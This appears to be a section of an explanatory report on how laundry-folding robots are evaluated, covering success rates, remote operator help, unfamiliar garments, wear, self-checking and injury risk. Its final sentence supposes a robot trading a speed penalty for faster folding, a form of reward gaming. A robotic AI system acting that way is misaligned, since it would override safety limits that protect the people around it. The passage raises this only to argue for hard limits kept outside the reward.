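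The standard would help with Gobano's figure too, because the company would have to state that its scope was white towels and how often a person stepped in. But a Solve doesn't require anyone outside the company to choose the homes or grade the folds. *Sunday declares laundry “solved”* (2026), from the trade site humanoid.guide, says Sunday discloses more than almost anyone in the industry, but still calls the result "self-graded homework". Sunday has put its evaluation videos online, so outsiders could regrade the folds, though they couldn't change which homes it picked.

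Sunday had spent months testing in employees' homes and Airbnbs, NewsAnyway reports. *ACT-2 Preview* doesn't give the number of homes behind the 785 attempts, which matters because attempts in the same home may not be independent. Sunday's margin of error, 0.3 percentage points, matches the formula for independent attempts. If one home in ten has something that makes the robot fail, such as a very soft bed, a test in ten homes has a 35% chance of including none of those homes.

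### Help from a remote operator

Weave Robotics sells a stationary folding robot, Isaac 0, in the Bay Area for $7,999 or $450 a month. It takes 30 to 90 minutes to fold a load, according to New Atlas' *This robot can fold your laundry*. When a fold goes wrong, an employee looks through the robot's cameras and steers its arms for 5 to 10 seconds to correct it. The robot folds T-shirts, shorts and long-sleeved tops by itself but needs help with trousers, underwear and pillowcases. KTVU's *San Francisco tech company debuts laundry-folding robot* lists pillowcases among the items the robot can fold. Because employees can help with a fold remotely, a list of what the product can fold doesn't show what the robot can fold alone.

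Remote help can make the same work look very different depending on what the company counts. Suppose a load of 30 garments takes an hour, and an operator corrects ten of them for eight seconds each:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Garments folded in the end | 100% |
| Time without remote control | 97.8% |
| Garments folded without help | 67% |
| Corrections per load | 10 |

A company could truthfully advertise any of these numbers. Weave, which uses a model from Physical Intelligence, reports autonomy as a share of total time and interventions per load in a section it wrote for a Physical Intelligence post (2026). When Physical Intelligence included Weave's recordings in the model's general training, interventions per load at a San Francisco laundromat fell by 50%, and runs of two or more missed grasps fell by 42%. These measures are useful, although both companies have an interest in the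 result.

The same post describes a packing robot from another company, Ultra, that worked a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If this is also a share of time, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. A warehouse manager would want to know whether that was one long intervention or, say, 130 corrections of eight seconds each.

Steering time also doesn't include the time spent watching the robot. In the example, the operator steers for only 80 seconds, but if someone has to watch the whole load to catch mistakes, that takes an hour of human work, as much as the robot saves. If the robot can recognise its own mistakes and call for help, one operator can look after many robots.

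Customers may object to the cameras as well. New Atlas reports that Weave's operators see video from the robot's head and wrist but hear no sound. The company's next robot, Isaac 1, moves around the house, and Weave promises in its FAQ to provide remote assistance when needed "to guarantee we complete tasks". Manton Reece (2026), who quotes this promise on his blog, thinks a home robot isn't ready until it can work by itself and in private.

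Sunday plans to send in an operator only when a customer asks, and says it won't collect training data from those sessions. This protects privacy, but the customer has to notice the robot's mistakes. Sunday also gives up recordings of failures its own tests missed, which are probably the most useful recordings it could get.

### What outsiders have seen

The South Korean company LG showed its home robot, CLOiD, at the CES trade fair in January 2026. On stage, the robot took a damp towel from a person and put it in a washing machine, and at LG's booth it slowly folded a basket of white towels, according to Hunker's *Laundry-Folding Robot Steals The Spotlight With Groundbreaking CES Debut*. Popular Science, citing CNET, reported that the robot took 30 seconds to fold a towel that a handler had already laid out, and that it couldn't take the towel from a hamper itself. LG had not announced a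 price or release date at the time, according to BGR's *Goodbye Folding Laundry*. The staged demonstration gives little evidence of how often the robot fails, but reporters could see how much a person had prepared, which is hard to tell from a company's success rate.

The journalist Joanna Stern watched a different machine for longer, as she describes in *Lessons from a Laundry-Folding Robot*. In the summer of 2025, the start-up 7X Robotics set up two arms, some webcams and a laptop in her basement for a few days. The robot had never been in her home, and nobody at the company chose the shirts. It folded each of her T-shirts in two to three minutes and spent most of that time flattening the shirt. Stern gives no success rate.

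Outsiders can also check a method by rebuilding it. LeRobot's *Unfolding Robotics* documents every step of an open project that used eight two-armed robots and about 131 hours of demonstrations to fold T-shirts with 90% success. At that rate, a load of 50 would have about five failures, while at Sunday's reported rate one load in three would have any. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but LeRobot's result illustrates how hard it is to reach 99%.

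Laundroid, an earlier Japanese folding machine backed by Panasonic, failed to reach the market because of high costs and poor reliability, according to Nakamura (2026). Its maker, Seven Dreamers, went bankrupt in April 2019, owing about $20 million. Another company, FoldiMate, closed without bringing its folding machine to market. The machine required owners to clip on each garment by hand, which left them with much of the tedious work.

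### Why results drop outside the test

**Unfamiliar garments and rooms** can turn an excellent robot into a useless one. Sunday measured this by training several models with different amounts of general data, mostly recordings of people doing household tasks in sensor gloves. It then gave every model the same folding training and tested it under familiar and new conditions, with 50 attempts behind each success rate:

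| Share of the general data | Familiar conditions | New conditions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 14% |
| 12% | 100% | 90% |
| 50% | 100% | 96% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

A robot trained without the general data almost never failed under familiar conditions but failed six times in seven under new ones. Adding the general data nearly closed this gap, but the result varied by test. Another chart in *ACT-2 Preview* shows a success rate of only 76% with about the same small share of data.

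A towel line avoids most of the problem because the same white towels come back every week under the same lights. In a home, the clothes change as a child outgrows a jumper or someone buys a silk blouse. Blouses had the lowest success rate in Sunday's test, with one failure in 19 attempts, and the company suspects that light, floppy fabric gives the robot too few stable features to aim at. That explanation is plausible, though one failure is weak evidence for it.

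Wear and drift change the robot itself. If a camera a metre above the table turns by one degree, everything it sees appears to shift by about 1.7 cm on the table, enough to make a gripper miss a hem. A camera on the wrist can help the robot correct its aim, unless it is also misaligned. Rubber fingertips also become smoother with use and may start to slip.

Short tests reveal little about wear. A laundry that runs a robot for 16 hours a day uses it for 5,840 hours a year, so Gobano's 18-hour run covers about 0.3% of that. Nakamura reports Weave's claim that Isaac 0 has run for more than 2,000 hours, but the total doesn't show how long any one gripper lasted. The towel line will wear out its grippers much sooner than a home will. However, a technician there can replace fingertips on a schedule and check the cameras each morning, while a family will probably notice a problem only when folds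 start to go wrong.

A short test may miss rare garment conditions that the robot can't handle. Suppose one garment in 2,000 arrives in such a condition, such as a shirt with its sleeve knotted around a belt. A test with 785 attempts has a 68% chance of including no such garment, but 1,000 households that each wash 50 garments a week would produce about 25 of them every week.

The towel line has its own rare states, such as a torn hem or a bath mat among the towels. These are easier to handle than the rare states in homes because there are fewer kinds and a worker can remove the item. The company can also add each new case to its training data, and the next robot will probably encounter the same case. Homes differ more from each other, so a case from one home may never appear in the next.

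Errors the robot doesn't notice end up on the finished stack, and some are invisible to a camera. Human skin can sense whether something is wet or dry, as the roboticist Danica Kragic points out in Knowable Magazine. A person would put a damp shirt aside, but a robot that relies on cameras may fold it and leave it to go musty. An industrial laundry can prevent this by drying every towel the same way before it reaches the robot, and it can also inspect a sample from each stack.

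**Criteria that nobody labelled** cause a different kind of error, in which the robot does what its training rewarded and the fold is still wrong. Sunday's quality rating has no separate deduction for wrinkles, so a creased shirt could get five stars. The rating also doesn't cover whether the shirt fits the owner's drawer. Stern's robot folded T-shirts slightly differently from how she would. She found the result acceptable, but another owner might refold every shirt.

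Even Weave's operators, who step in to get "presentable" folds, work to the company's definition of that word, which the customer may not share. A hotel can send back towels that don't meet its standard, but a family is more likely to refold a few shirts and eventually stop using the robot.

### Noticing a bad fold and trying again

More training data helps with all five problems, but no company can collect examples of everything. Engineers mainly deal with this by having the robot check its work and retry when something goes wrong. Gobano calls this a core part of its system, and Sunday shows Memo picking up clothes that have fallen on the floor.

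Some simple arithmetic shows why checking is so effective. Let s be the chance that a try produces a good fold, and u the chance that it produces a bad one that the robot doesn't notice. In all other cases, the robot notices the failure and tries again. If each try has the same chances, the results are

$$\text{share of bad folds on the stack} = \frac{u}{s+u}, \qquad \text{average number of tries} = \frac{1}{s+u}$$

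For a robot that folds well on 80% of its tries, this gives:

| Failures that the robot notices | Bad folds on the stack | Average tries per towel |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 50% | 11.1% | 1.11 |
| 90% | 2.4% | 1.22 |
| 98% | 0.5% | 1.24 |

A robot that fails on one try in five can therefore still deliver 99.5% good folds, the rate Gobano reports, if it detects nearly all its mistakes. Without knowing how Gobano counts towels the robot returns to the heap, a reader can't tell whether the robot rarely fails or fails often and recovers well. For the laundry, the difference mainly affects speed, which is one reason to publish throughput alongside the success rate.

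The check can also be too strict. If the robot detects 98% of its bad folds but also rejects 10% of its good ones, it needs an average of 1.38 tries per towel, compared with 1.24 if it accepted every good fold, and the finished stack is no better.

The formula assumes that each try's chance of success is independent of earlier failures. This is reasonable if the gripper slipped, and Gobano's method of returning the towel to the heap makes the assumption more likely to hold, since the towel will lie differently the next time. The assumption is wrong if the camera has moved or the robot can't fold that kind of garment. The robot then needs a limit on the number of tries and somewhere to put the garment. On the towel line, it can leave the item for a worker. At home, the items left in the basket will be the difficult ones, so a robot that folds 45 of 50 garments may save less than 90% of the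 work.

Checking doesn't help with mistakes that the cameras can't show, such as a hidden wad of cloth. Adding a different kind of measurement, such as the thickness of the finished stack, would catch more. This suits a towel line well because correctly folded towels of the same type should all have about the same thickness.

### When a failure can't be undone

Retrying works well for laundry because a failed fold usually does no lasting harm. Clothes don't break when a robot drops them, and they are unlikely to hurt anyone. Nakamura considers this one reason companies have chosen folding as a first household task. A family that washes 50 garments a week washes 2,600 a year, and at Sunday's reported rate about 23 would need refolding, which would take perhaps half an hour.

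The same rate would be unacceptable for cups. A robot that puts away ten cups a day and breaks 0.9% of them would break about 33 a year. It can't retry with a crushed cup, so it has to detect the problem while it can still loosen its grip. That requires a fast signal, such as the force on its fingers.

An injury is much worse than a failed fold, and success rates hardly help in estimating the risk. Even if nobody was hurt in any of Sunday's 785 attempts, the risk of injury could still be as high as 0.38% per garment, at 95% confidence. That would mean about ten injuries a year for a family that folds 2,600 garments. The real risk is surely far lower, but the evidence for that has to come from elsewhere, such as limits on the speed and force of the arms. Sunday shows a child playing near Memo, which is a useful demonstration but can't establish that accidents are rare.

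A commercial laundry can fence off a robot and train its staff to stay clear. In a home, even a small risk of the robot hitting or crushing a child could make having it fold laundry much less appealing, as Popular Science points out. BGR reports that LG chose a wheeled base for CLOiD partly because it is less likely to tip over if a child or pet pushes it. The robot that dressed people in Hao and colleagues' study stopped whenever the force exceeded 18 newtons, regardless of its learned reward. Such a limit has to stay outside the reward, because if dangerous speed only incurred a penalty, the robot could accept that penalty in exchange for folding the next shirt sooner.
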